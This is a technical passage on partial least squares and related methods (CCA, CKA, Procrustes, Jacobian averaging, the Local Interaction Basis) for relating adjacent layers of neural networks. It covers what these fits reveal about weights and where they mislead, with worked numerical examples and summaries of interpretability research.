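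SVCCA applies the variance cut to each layer separately, so it can discard directions that strongly affect the later layer. In the four-input example, a cut at 80 per cent would discard x₂, which produces 69 per cent of the later layer's variance. A cut at 99 per cent would keep x₂, but in a wide layer it can still cause a smaller loss of the same kind. Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, used SVCCA to match the units of separately trained networks and found that the results depended on how many directions they kept.

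Uriot and Izzo also tried ridge CCA, which adds a penalty instead of making a cut, and there the results were not sensitive to the size of the penalty. For directions of length one, ridge CCA maximises

cov(t, u)/√((var(t) + κ)(var(u) + κ)),

where κ is the penalty. With κ = 0 this is the correlation. As κ grows, the variances make less and less difference to the denominator, until the covariance alone decides the ranking. Ridge CCA therefore runs continuously from CCA to PLS. In the example, the two pairs tie at κ = 0, but at κ = 1 they score 0.80 and 0.67, and any positive penalty puts x₁ with y₁ first. Penalising only the later layer leads to the ranking of reduced-rank regression instead.

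PLS can be understood as CCA with the heaviest possible penalty on directions that vary little. The penalty keeps PLS from magnifying noise, but it also pushes low-variance directions into later components, even when they drive the later layer.

### When each ranking is the one wanted

Reduced-rank regression is useful for finding the fewest directions needed to reproduce the later layer, for instance when someone wants to replace a large weight matrix with a narrower one. It needs enough inputs to estimate the inverse of the earlier layer's covariance matrix reliably.

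CCA is better for finding out whether a pattern in one layer is also present in the other, however faint. It requires reliable estimates of both layers' inverse covariance matrices. It is the least informative choice when the step between the layers is exactly linear, because the answer is known beforehand.

PLS requires no matrix inverse, which is an advantage when the inputs are few or the units strongly correlated. It describes what varies strongly in both layers at once. *Latent Variable Models in the Era of Industrial Big Data* (2022) motivates PLS this way, arguing that correlation alone may eliminate important information from the original tables. The example shows that covariance can also leave important information to later components, so reports of PLS components should give both the covariance of each component and the variance it explains in the later layer.

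None of these criteria takes the rest of the network into account, so a direction may explain much of the later layer's variance but have little influence on the final output, or the reverse.

### Similarity scores from the same singular values

Researchers often compare layers with a single number, and two of the most familiar measures summarise the singular values of C. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to compare network layers, uses the sum of the squared singular values, while the orthogonal Procrustes distance uses the sum of the singular values.

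CKA starts from inputs rather than units. For each layer, it takes the dot product between the centred activations for every pair of inputs, which measures how alike the layer makes them. It then asks whether the two layers agree on which inputs are alike. Multiplying the two tables of dot products entry by entry and adding up the results gives n² times the sum of the squared entries of C, or equivalently of its squared singular values. With Σ_X and Σ_Y for the covariance matrices of the two layers, and ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries, the score is

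CKA = ‖C‖²/(‖Σ_X‖ ‖Σ_Y‖).

The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the four-input example, the numerator is 4² + 3² = 25. The squared variances sum to 4² + 1² = 17 in the earlier layer and 4² + 9² = 97 in the later one, so the score is 25/√(17·97), or about 0.62.

The CKA score is far below 1 even though the later layer is an exact linear function of the earlier one. The dot product of the first two inputs is 3 in the earlier layer, where x₁ dominates, but tripling x₂ makes it −5 in the later layer. CKA measures whether the layers arrange the inputs in the same way, and a linear layer can rearrange them considerably, so a low score between adjacent layers is not evidence that the map between them is nonlinear.

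The Procrustes distance measures how close the earlier layer can get to the later one by rotation and reflection alone. Kornblith and colleagues derive the best rotation from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. It turns each PLS-SVD direction in the earlier layer onto its partner in the later layer, without stretching anything. The remaining squared distance per input is the total variance of both layers minus twice the sum of the singular values. In the example this is 5 + 13 − 2·7 = 4, the error left because a rotation can't triple x₂. The method needs layers of equal width, but *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) notes that adding columns of zeros to the narrower table solves this.

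Squaring gives the large singular values more weight. In the example with correlated units, where the later units were x₁ and x₁ − x₂, the first singular value accounts for 99 per cent of the sum of squares but only 91 per cent of the plain sum.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a difference of this kind in BERT, a transformer language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a linear classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the rest. They counted a change as detectable when the similarity score shifted by more than it does between two networks trained from different random starts. They tested projection-weighted CCA as well, which gives more weight to canonical directions that account for more of the layer's activations.

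| Score | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The classifier's accuracy was initially 80 per cent, and guessing would give 50, so CKA failed to detect the loss of most of the information the classifier was using. PLS could have the same problem, because a few leading components can account for nearly all the squared covariance between two layers while omitting information that the network represents weakly. Projection-weighted CCA was also unreliable. It measured a greater distance between layer 7 in two networks with different random initializations than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network.

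In a different test, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks from different initializations and checked how often a layer's most similar layer in another network was the corresponding one. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time and linear regression 45.4 per cent, while no version of CCA or SVCCA exceeded 15.1 per cent. The sum of the squared singular values of C, which is linear CKA without its denominator, succeeded only 22.2 per cent of the time, so the raw singular values are a poor basis for comparing one pair of layers with another.

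The ranking did not hold for transformers. With activations taken after the residual addition, CCA with squared correlations found the right layer 95.2 per cent of the time, against 73.6 per cent for linear CKA. Both tests compared layers across separately trained networks, so neither shows which method best recovers the connection between adjacent layers.

### Rotation and rescaling

PLS finds the same patterns whichever set of perpendicular axes describes a layer, so it does not favor patterns that coincide with single units. Rotating the earlier layer replaces X with XU, where U is a rotation matrix. C then becomes UᵀC, which has the same singular values, and each direction w becomes Uᵀw. The scores do not change, because XUUᵀw = Xw. The same argument works for the later layer.

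Rescaling individual units does change the components. The methods compare as follows, where "same" means that the scores and their ranking survive.

| Change | PLS | Reduced-rank regression | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate either layer | Same | Same | Same |
| Rescale units in the earlier layer | Different | Same | Same |
| Rescale units in the later layer | Different | Different | Same |

CCA's components stay the same under any invertible linear change to a layer's activations. Every such change consists of a rotation, a rescaling along the axes and another rotation, so a method unaffected by both rotation and rescaling is unaffected by all of them. PLS is unaffected by rotation, but it can't also become unaffected by rescaling unless it gives up all information about scale. Standardising every unit to a variance of one makes the result independent of the units' scales, but then a rotation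 beforehand changes the components.

This matters because the scale of a unit can be arbitrary. With ReLU units, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its constant by three, and dividing its outgoing weights by three, leaves the network's output unchanged. Doing this to x₂ in the example reduces its weight to y₂ from 3 to 1 and raises their covariance from 3 to 9. PLS now puts x₂ with y₂ first, although the later layer computes the same values as before. Changing the weights generally cannot rotate a ReLU layer's activations without also changing the network's function, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately.

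Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless argue for keeping scale, because gradient descent is sensitive to it and networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components. Their transformer results give this some support. Each sublayer multiplies its normalised units by learned factors, and measuring activations after this step instead of before it raised linear CKA's accuracy from 78.6 to 95.6 per cent. CCA is unaffected by this scaling, so its accuracy stayed at 87.8 per cent. Scale evidently carries information about a trained network, but a unit with a large scale doesn't necessarily have a strong connection to the next layer. A study of connections should therefore compare PLS with and without standardised units.

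### PLS-SVD as a distance between trained models

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) applies PLS to network representations, but to compare models rather than adjacent layers. The paper covers models that score each possible label by the dot product of an embedding of the input and an "unembedding" of the label, as many language models and image classifiers do. If two such models give identical probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, earlier theory guarantees that the embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues asked how much of this guarantee holds when the probabilities are only close.

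Their measure standardises every unit, takes the singular values of the cross-covariance matrix, and subtracts their mean from one. It equals zero when one standardised table is a rotation of the other. The four-input example scores 0 because standardising removes the factor of three that lowered its CKA. The example with correlated units scores 0.16 even though it is just as linear, so this distance isn't a test of linearity either. To address this, Nielsen and colleagues first multiply the embeddings by differences between unembeddings, so that linearly equivalent models get the same value.

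Nielsen and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models, a standard measure of how far apart their output probabilities are, can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from any linear relation. They swap the positions of some labels and their clusters of inputs, then lengthen the unembeddings so that both models give nearly all the probability to the same answers. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the PLS-SVD distance stayed above 0.999.

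They also prove a positive result using a stricter distance, based on how the models' log probabilities vary across inputs and labels. If that distance is at most ε, the PLS-SVD distance is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the embedding. Since the PLS-SVD distance never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M).

Trained models did not always come that close. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional embeddings had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between automobiles and ships and the other between automobiles and horses. The stricter distance between them was about 1.55, which gives a bound of about 6.2, too large to be useful. On a synthetic classification task, wider networks had more similar probabilities and more similar embeddings, and the two distances appeared to be related even where the bound was too large to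 be useful.

These results show that the singular values from PLS can be used in a proof about a model's outputs, provided the units are standardised and the layer is the last one. Nielsen and colleagues say that extending the analysis to earlier layers would require identifiability results for intermediate representations, which remain an open problem.

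## Reading the components as weights between the layers

PLS components can be compared with trained weights because the weights determine the cross-covariance matrix. If the earlier layer feeds the later one through one weight matrix and no nonlinearity, then Y = XW, and

C = XᵀY/n = XᵀXW/n = ΣW,

where Σ is again the covariance matrix of the earlier layer. Papers that use column vectors write the layer as y = Wx, and their version of the formula is C = ΣWᵀ.

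PLS therefore works from the weights after Σ has mixed them. In the example that introduced C, this mixing gave unit 2 of the earlier layer a covariance of 4 with a later unit it does not feed and a covariance of zero with the one it does feed.

The mixing is simplest along the earlier layer's principal components. Let e be one of them, with variance λ. Moving the earlier layer one unit along e changes the later layer by eᵀW, and C contains this change multiplied by λ, since eᵀC = λeᵀW. A direction with a variance of 100 therefore contributes ten thousand times as much to C as one with a variance of 0.01, even if W produces changes of the same size for both.

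Multiplying C by the inverse of Σ removes the mixing, since Σ⁻¹C = W. The product Σ⁻¹C is the least squares fit, which PLS reaches when it includes all its components. If some directions in the earlier layer never vary, Σ has no inverse, and the full fit recovers only the part of W that acts on the directions that do vary. The recorded activations don't depend on the rest of W, so no method can recover it from them alone.

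If the earlier units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, C is proportional to the weight matrix W, and the PLS components are the singular vectors of W. Otherwise, the components depend on both the inputs and the network.

### One component as a connection

The fitted map is a sum of simple matrices, one for each component. If rₖ is the adjusted direction for component k, which applies to the original activations, and qₖ is its loading in the later layer, then

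B = r₁q₁ᵀ + r₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a matrix of rank one. It computes a single number from the earlier layer, the score tₖ = Xrₖ, and adds qₖ multiplied by that number to the later layer. The component's input direction is rₖ, its output direction is qₖ, and its strength is the length of qₖ. Between two layers of 4,096 units, each component has 8,192 coefficients, compared with 16.8 million for a full weight matrix.

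Strengths are comparable only if the scores have the same scale. Multiplying the length of qₖ by the standard deviation of tₖ corrects for differences in scale, and the square of the product is the variance that the component explains.

The pattern to add to the earlier layer to activate component k is its loading pₖ, which generally differs from the direction the component reads. Adding pₖ to the activations raises the score tₖ by one and leaves all the other scores unchanged, so the fitted map predicts that the later layer will change by qₖ. An intervention on the network can test this prediction.

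For a linear layer Y = XW, each component exactly predicts how the layer responds when the earlier units change together in the pattern pₖ, even if PLS stops after one component. This is because the loading qₖ = Yᵀtₖ/(tₖᵀtₖ) equals Wᵀpₖ, which is the layer's response to pₖ. Inferring the effect of a single unit from a component can give the wrong answer.

### A connection that the network lacks

Suppose the earlier layer has two units with variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The later layer has one unit that copies the first of these, so y = x₁ and the trained weights are (1, 0). The covariances of x₁ and x₂ with y are (1, 0.9).

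With one component, the fitted coefficients are (0.53, 0.47). The fit explains 96 per cent of the variance in y, yet it gives nearly half the weight to x₂, which has no connection to y. If x₂ rose by one while x₁ stayed fixed, the fit would predict a rise of 0.47 in y, but y would not change. The fit still correctly predicts the effect of a change along the loading p₁, which is (0.71, 0.71). Raising both units by 0.71 raises y by 0.71, as predicted.

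The second component contributes (0.47, −0.47), which brings the total to (1, 0). On its own, this component also looks like a connection from x₂, but a negative one. Neither component matches the wiring, and the false connection disappears only because the two x₂ weights cancel when the components are added.

The error arises because the covariances scale each part of the weights by the earlier layer's variance in that direction. The weights are half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so the sum and the difference of the two units are equally important in the network. But the earlier layer's variance is 1.9 along the first direction and only 0.1 along the second, so the covariances are 0.95 of (1, 1) plus 0.05 of (1, −1). Because of this 19 to 1 ratio, the first PLS component consists almost entirely of the sum.

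The same calculation for other correlations gives the following one-component fits.

| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 89.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 95.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 99.5% |

The false coefficient grows with the correlation, while the variance explained first falls and then recovers. A very good fit is therefore no evidence that the coefficients are right. At a correlation of 0.99, the fit leaves only half a per cent of the variance unexplained, yet it does not distinguish the connected unit from the unconnected one.

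Including every component fixes this example because y depends only on x₁ and x₂. If y also contained something missing from the earlier layer's table, such as information that attention brings from other tokens, the second component would be much harder to estimate than the first. With independent noise in y, the standard error of a least squares coefficient along (1, −1) is about 4.4 times as large as along (1, 1). Cross-validation might then leave out the second component because it adds little to the prediction, so the number of components that predicts best can be too small to remove false connections.

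### Nonlinear layers and the average Jacobian

A nonlinear layer's response to a small change depends on the input, so there is no single weight matrix for the fit to recover. The Jacobian J describes this response at one input. The entry in row i and column j is the derivative of later unit i's activation with respect to earlier unit j's activation. For a linear layer, J is Wᵀ at every input.

Stein's lemma connects the Jacobian to the covariances. If the earlier layer's activations follow a Gaussian distribution, then

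C = Σ·E[J]ᵀ,

where E[J] is the average of J over the inputs. The full linear fit is then Σ⁻¹C = E[J]ᵀ, so it estimates the average Jacobian.

The proof is short for one earlier unit x with mean zero and variance s². The Gaussian density φ has the special property that its slope is φ′(x) = −(x/s²)φ(x). If the later unit computes f(x), integration by parts gives

E[f′(x)] = ∫f′φ dx = −∫fφ′ dx = (1/s²)∫x·f·φ dx = cov(x, f)/s².

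The left side is an average of derivatives, and the right side is the regression slope. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives the version for many units and uses it to explain the Jacobian lens. This method, from researchers at Anthropic, averages the Jacobians from a middle layer of a language model to the last layer and uses the average to translate activations into words.

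In a ReLU layer, the average Jacobian for later unit j is the unit's trained weights multiplied by the fraction of input vectors on which it fires. The unit computes max(0, zⱼ), where zⱼ is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant bias, so its derivatives are the trained weights when zⱼ is positive and zero when zⱼ is negative. If the weighted sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit fires on a fraction 0.5 of input vectors when the bias is 0 and about 0.023 when the bias is −2.

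The full fit therefore gives the weights into each unit in the right proportions, but their sizes are not comparable between units. Dividing each unit's coefficients by the fraction of the time that unit fires, which can be calculated from the later layer's table, restores the trained weights. This works only if the inputs are Gaussian and the fit is complete.

Differences in bias also distort the order of the components. With the same incoming weights, a unit with a bias of −2 has covariances 22 times smaller than a unit with a bias of zero, so its connections tend to appear only in late components. Standardising the later units reduces this ratio to about 2.8, because a unit that rarely fires also has little variance.

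### Brillinger's result

David Brillinger found a related result that needs no derivatives. Suppose a later unit's average response is g(α + xβ), where β contains its weights and g can be almost any function. If x is Gaussian, the least squares coefficients are proportional to β.

This holds because y depends on x only through the weighted sum u = xβ. When x is Gaussian, the part of x that is uncorrelated with u is also independent of u, so it can't covary with y. The covariance of x with y is therefore proportional to the covariance of x with u, which is Σβ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ leaves kβ, where k = cov(y, u)/var(u). For a ReLU unit, k equals the fraction of inputs on which the unit is active. It can also be zero, for example when g(u) = g(−u).

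Stopping PLS early causes the same errors as before, scaled by k. In the example with correlated inputs, if the inputs were Gaussian and the later unit computed the ReLU of x₁ with zero bias, one component would give coefficients of (0.26, 0.24) and the full fit would give (0.5, 0).

Polson, Sokolov and Xu (2021), in *Deep Learning Partial Least Squares*, use Brillinger's result to justify linear estimates of a network's weights and claim that the result extends to deep ReLU networks. Their procedure regresses the network's output on its input to estimate the first weight matrix, uses that estimate to compute the first layer's activations, and then regresses the output on those activations to estimate the next matrix.

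The extension has two problems. First, Brillinger's result requires Gaussian predictors at every step, but activations after a ReLU are never negative, so they cannot be Gaussian. Second, Polson and colleagues assume that each row of coefficients estimates a single unit's weights up to scale, which is generally false even at the first regression with Gaussian input. An output of a deep network depends on many weighted sums of the input, so by Stein's lemma its regression coefficients are a mixture of the weights into all the first layer's units.

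Fitting adjacent layers avoids the second problem. If one matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity separate the layers, each later unit depends on a single weighted sum, as Brillinger's result requires. Two successive points in a transformer's residual stream don't meet this condition, because the MLP between them has its own hidden layer.

### When the activations are not Gaussian

Real activations are not Gaussian, and this can cause serious problems even with complete fits. In the following example, the later unit computes y = max(0, x₁), which does not depend on x₂.

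| Input | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On all four inputs y equals 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the full fit has coefficients (0.5, 0.5) and explains all the variance. The average Jacobian is (0.5, 0), because the unit is active on half the inputs and does not depend on x₂. The fit shows a false connection from x₂ to y because x₂ is the absolute value of x₁, the term a linear fit needs to reproduce the ReLU. Mixing by Σ is not the cause here, since the two earlier units are uncorrelated.

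Yan and colleagues give a formula for the gap between the full fit and the average Jacobian. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, the gradient of the log density is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ). For any other smooth distribution, the gradient differs from this by some amount r(x), and the gap is the average product of the centred output with r(x). The gap is zero if the distribution is Gaussian or the layer is linear, so a full fit to a self-contained layer can show a false connection only if the layer is nonlinear and its inputs aren't Gaussian.

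The paper also estimates the errors on Qwen3-8B, a language model, for maps from each layer to the last. Both the error from nonlinearity and the error from non-Gaussian activations shrank as the starting layer approached the last one, which is mildly encouraging for adjacent layers. The reported agreement between the predicted and measured totals is less convincing, because the predicted total adds a squared error in the output to a squared difference between slopes, which have different units. The paper is presented as work in progress.

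Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian argument for transformers because transformer activations have heavy-tailed distributions, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Polson and colleagues are more optimistic. They mention an extension of Stein's lemma to mixtures of Gaussians with different scales, which can have heavy tails, and a result by Hall and Li that most nonlinear regressions are nearly linear when there are many predictors. Neither result establishes whether the argument holds for a particular layer. Hall and Li's result applies to most of an enormous range of possible weights, and training may well select the exceptions.

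Even a perfect estimate of the average Jacobian, E[J], may not describe any particular input. Ostrow and colleagues computed Jacobians from a layer halfway through each of four open-source language models to its last layer, and found that the mean Jacobian's singular values could differ greatly from those of the individual Jacobians. For a direction v, they break the length of E[J]v into the average size of the response and its consistency across contexts and later token positions. A strong effect whose direction changes between contexts largely averages out.

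They also prove that a direction that ranks high in the average Jacobian may explain arbitrarily little of the variance in the activations. PLS takes this variance into account, because under the Gaussian assumption it finds directions w for which E[J]Σw has a large norm. It therefore favours directions that both vary a lot and have a consistent effect on the later layer, or that correlate with such directions.

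### The Local Interaction Basis

Anyone with access to the network can compute its derivatives exactly instead of estimating their average from covariances. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does this for a purpose close to that of PLS between adjacent layers. The method looks for directions in each layer such that few pairs across adjacent layers interact.

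The method first finds each layer's principal components, drops those with almost no variance, and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then works backwards from the last layer. For every input, it computes the Jacobian from the current layer's directions to those already chosen in the next layer. It stacks these Jacobians into one tall matrix and takes the matrix's right singular vectors as the new directions. Finally, it drops directions that have no effect on the next layer and scales the others by their singular values.

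Averaging the Jacobians may cancel a connection that is positive on half the inputs and negative on the other half, but when they are stacked, both halves count towards the singular values. The method also keeps low-variance directions that matter for the next layer, provided that the first cut does not remove them. PLS would leave many of these directions to late components.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the strength of each interaction and compared their new basis with ordinary principal components. In the middle layer of five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, they found about 14 features with no apparent use among the principal components and 3 in the new basis. The new basis needed fewer interactions than the principal components to preserve 99.9 per cent accuracy across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three.

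The results were clearer for small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. In all five networks, every pair of layers needed fewer interactions with partial least squares than with principal components, and about 25 interactions per pair were enough to preserve the accuracy. In each layer a single direction separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the direction to its typical value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This confirms what the direction represents, but it is not an improvement to the classifier because the procedure uses the correct label.

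The method largely failed on language models. In GPT2-small, the first four directions corresponded to a token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. Principal components gave very similar results. The researchers could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the interactions in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new basis had only a slight and noisy advantage. The new basis was consistently sparser on the much smaller TinyStories-1M, but the researchers concluded that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

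These results give little reason to expect that PLS would find interpretable connections in a language model. PLS uses less information about the computation than the Local Interaction Basis does, and it has the same limit on the number of directions. No one appears to have compared the two methods directly.

### Orthogonal directions and the true features

Part of the difficulty may come from singular value decomposition itself, which describes a matrix using directions at right angles. Suppose a layer has two real features. The first reads the direction (1, 0) and writes to later unit 1, and the second reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes to later unit 2. Each has a strength of one. The weight matrix is the sum of these two connections:

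| | Later unit 1 | Later unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier unit 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Earlier unit 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Its singular values are 1.26 and 0.63. The first pair of singular vectors reads from the direction (0.89, 0.45), which lies midway between the two features, and writes equally to both later units. The second pair reads from (0.45, −0.89), the direction of the difference between the features, and writes to the two later units with opposite signs. The decomposition is exact, but neither of its connections is one of those used to build the layer.

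If the inputs have equal variances and no correlation, PLS returns the same two components. More data would not help, since the problem persists even when the weights are known exactly. Singular value decomposition recovers the original connections only if the directions they read from are at right angles to each other, the directions they write to are also at right angles to each other, and no two connections have the same strength. The first two conditions can't hold for all features if a layer has more features than units.

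Any matrix of rank two or more can be split into rank-one connections in infinitely many ways. Replacing the adjusted directions with invertible mixtures of themselves, and changing the loadings to compensate, leaves the fitted map B unchanged. PLS picks one split by ranking covariances and keeping the scores uncorrelated, but the network's features may not meet these conditions.

Second derivatives can narrow the choice for smooth layers. They form a three-way table, with two indices for earlier units and one for later units. There is often only one way to split such a table into simple terms, even if the terms are not at right angles. PLS cannot use this information, because C and Σ contain only averages of products of two activations.

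### Large weights that do not help

Even if we knew the true features, we would still not know which connections between them matter. Anthropic's interpretability team calls a weight between two features an interference weight if it has no useful effect on the model's behaviour. Such weights arise when a layer has more features than units. The directions of unrelated features then overlap, so multiplying the matrices along the path between them produces a nonzero weight.

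Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using networks that passed 100 features through 20 dimensions. When they trained two such networks from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights of one were unrelated to those of the other. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. They describe the note as very preliminary.

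In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same effect in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They computed about 331 million "virtual weights" between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, and scored them on effectiveness and helpfulness. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss.

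On the direct path from the token "IN" to the outputs, the largest weight favours "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights favour pieces of Chinese characters and are among the helpful ones.

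Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. But nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so tens of millions would remain to be interpreted. Turner and colleagues suspect that progress depends more on finding a better set of features than on filtering the weights better.

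PLS would remove some interference, because a connection contributes little covariance if its source hardly varies on real inputs. Anthropic's earlier work similarly reduced the importance of weights between features that are rarely active together. But PLS measures effects on the next layer's activations, not on the loss. Whenever "IN" occurs, the direct path raises the value for "utions", so the connection would appear genuine in a fit to that path's output. If Y contained the total from all paths, the fit would instead show the effect that remains after the other paths are included. That is closer to what matters, but it still doesn't show whether the connection helps.

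### The same function with different hidden layers

A connection that PLS recovers correctly may still be an arbitrary feature of one network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies linear networks with one hidden layer, whose output is xW₁W₂. For any invertible matrix M, the weights W₁M and M⁻¹W₂ give the same output. But the hidden activations change, and the cross-covariance between the input and the hidden layer changes from ΣW₁ to ΣW₁M, where Σ is the input covariance. Unless M is a rotation or a reflection, PLS will generally find different components in two networks that compute the same function.

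Braun and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves by choosing weights that make the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant without changing what the network computes. In a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits, they also reshaped the hidden activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while keeping the predicted class of every training image.

The freedom also affects what a good linear fit means. When they used linear regression to predict one linear network's hidden layer from another's, the share of variance explained was only slightly higher on average if the networks computed the same function. It depended more on how the hidden layers treated information that the task doesn't need. These comparisons were between networks rather than between adjacent layers, but they give reason not to treat a high R² as evidence of a shared computation.

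Requiring robustness to noise in the weights restricts the hidden layer, because it favours solutions with small hidden activations and small output weights. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the input does not. In a linear network, robustness to weight noise determines the hidden layer up to rotation and reflection, neither of which affects PLS scores. The PLS components of such a network would then depend only on the data and the task. For trained ReLU networks the evidence is less direct. When the researchers added noise to the weights, versions they had expanded with useless, duplicated or rescaled units lost accuracy faster than the originals, although those with duplicated units were less affected than the other expanded versions.

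## What residual connections and large coordinates do to the fit

A linear map usually predicts one point of a transformer's residual stream from the previous one very accurately. Much of this accuracy comes from the residual connections, which carry the earlier activations forward, so a high R² between two successive points is weak evidence about what the block between them computes.

### Why the stream looks linear

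Let x be the stream before a block and f(x) what the block adds to it, so that y = x + f(x), with everything centred. The cross-covariance matrix is then

C = Σ + Cov(x, f(x)).

The left and right singular vectors of Σ are the same, and they are the principal components of the earlier layer. If the second term is small, PLS returns nearly these vectors, pairing each principal component of x with itself. The block's contribution shows mainly where two principal components have almost the same variance, so that a small term can mix them, and in directions where x hardly varies.

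Suppose that the block's output is uncorrelated with its input x and has 4 per cent of its variance. No linear map from x can predict any of this output, so the best linear prediction of y is x itself. If x has variance 1, y has variance 1.04, and this prediction gives an R² of 1/1.04, or 0.96. The same calculation for other output sizes gives the following.

| Variance of the block's output, relative to its input | R² between the two points of the stream |
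|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 4% | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

If the block's output is partly predictable, the best linear map for y is the identity map plus the best linear map for f(x). Both fits leave exactly the same errors, but R² compares these errors with different totals. Hence

1 − R²(stream) = (1 − R²(block)) · var(f)/var(y),

where each variance is summed over all units. For two blocks whose outputs have 4 per cent of the later stream's variance, block values of 0.22 and 0.996 become stream values of 0.969 and 0.9998.

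The identity map, y = x, serves as a baseline. Its error is var(f), so by the formula, the fitted map's error divided by the identity map's error is 1 − R²(block). If a study reports both errors, readers can calculate how much of the block's own output is linear in x.

### A connection hidden by copying

Stopping PLS early causes another problem. Suppose a residual stream has two uncorrelated units, with variances of 9 and 1, and a block adds half of unit 2 to unit 1. Copying the block's input x already explains 98 per cent of the variance in its output y. The cross-covariance between x and y is 9 for unit 1 with itself, 1 for unit 2 with itself, 0.5 for unit 2 of x with unit 1 of y, and 0 for unit 1 of x with unit 2 of y.

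| | Later unit 1 | Later unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier unit 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Earlier unit 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first pair of directions is (0.998, 0.056) and (1.000, 0.006), which is nearly unit 1 paired with itself. In PLS-SVD, the second pair is nearly unit 2 paired with itself, so the block's only connection, from unit 2 to unit 1, barely shows. PLS regression captures it better because its second component maps unit 2 to (0.44, 1.00), where 0.44 reflects the connection and 1.00 reflects the residual copy of unit 2.

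Subtracting the identity map from a fit with too few components makes the result more misleading. With one component, the fitted map has a coefficient of about 0 from unit 2 to itself. Subtracting 1 leaves about −1, which suggests that the block erases unit 2, when in fact PLS has not yet fitted that unit. Subtracting x from y before fitting is safer. In this example, PLS then finds the connection with one component, whose direction is (0, 1) in the earlier layer and (1, 0) in the block's output.

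### What researchers have measured between layers

None of the following studies used PLS. Most fitted ordinary least squares, so their R² is an upper limit on the R² that PLS could reach on the same fitting data.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared successive layers of language models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They centred both tables and divided each by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With X̃ and Ỹ for the results, their score is

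1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²,

where A can be any square matrix. They describe it as a generalised Procrustes similarity, but Procrustes allows A only to rotate or reflect. Since A can be anything here, and Ỹ has a total size of one, the score is simply the R² of least squares on the data used for fitting.

The scores were close to 1 in every model, and the paper reports 0.99. The researchers attribute these high values partly to how little each block adds, as the derivation predicts. When they subtracted x from y, the scores fell considerably. The lower scores are the informative ones, because subtracting x removes only the copied part from the total and leaves the errors of the fit unchanged.

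The paper also gives evidence that making layers more similar can make what the blocks add less linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small models with a penalty that pulled the residual stream at successive layers closer together, and the blocks' additions became less linear. The researchers suggest that the models compensated for the lost variety with more nonlinear processing.

A year earlier, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, compared linear regression with the identity map in a 48-layer GPT-2 and a 24-layer BERT. They fitted the regressions on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, taking one random token position from each, and tested them on 3,000 others. They computed R² for each unit separately and then averaged the results, so units with large variance could not dominate the score.

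Regression beat the identity map throughout both models. In BERT, the identity map failed completely between most layers, so a residual connection does not guarantee that copying works well. One likely reason is that BERT normalises the stream after each addition, which also rescales the part carried forward. The study is old, but its held-out test and baseline make it more informative than some later ones.

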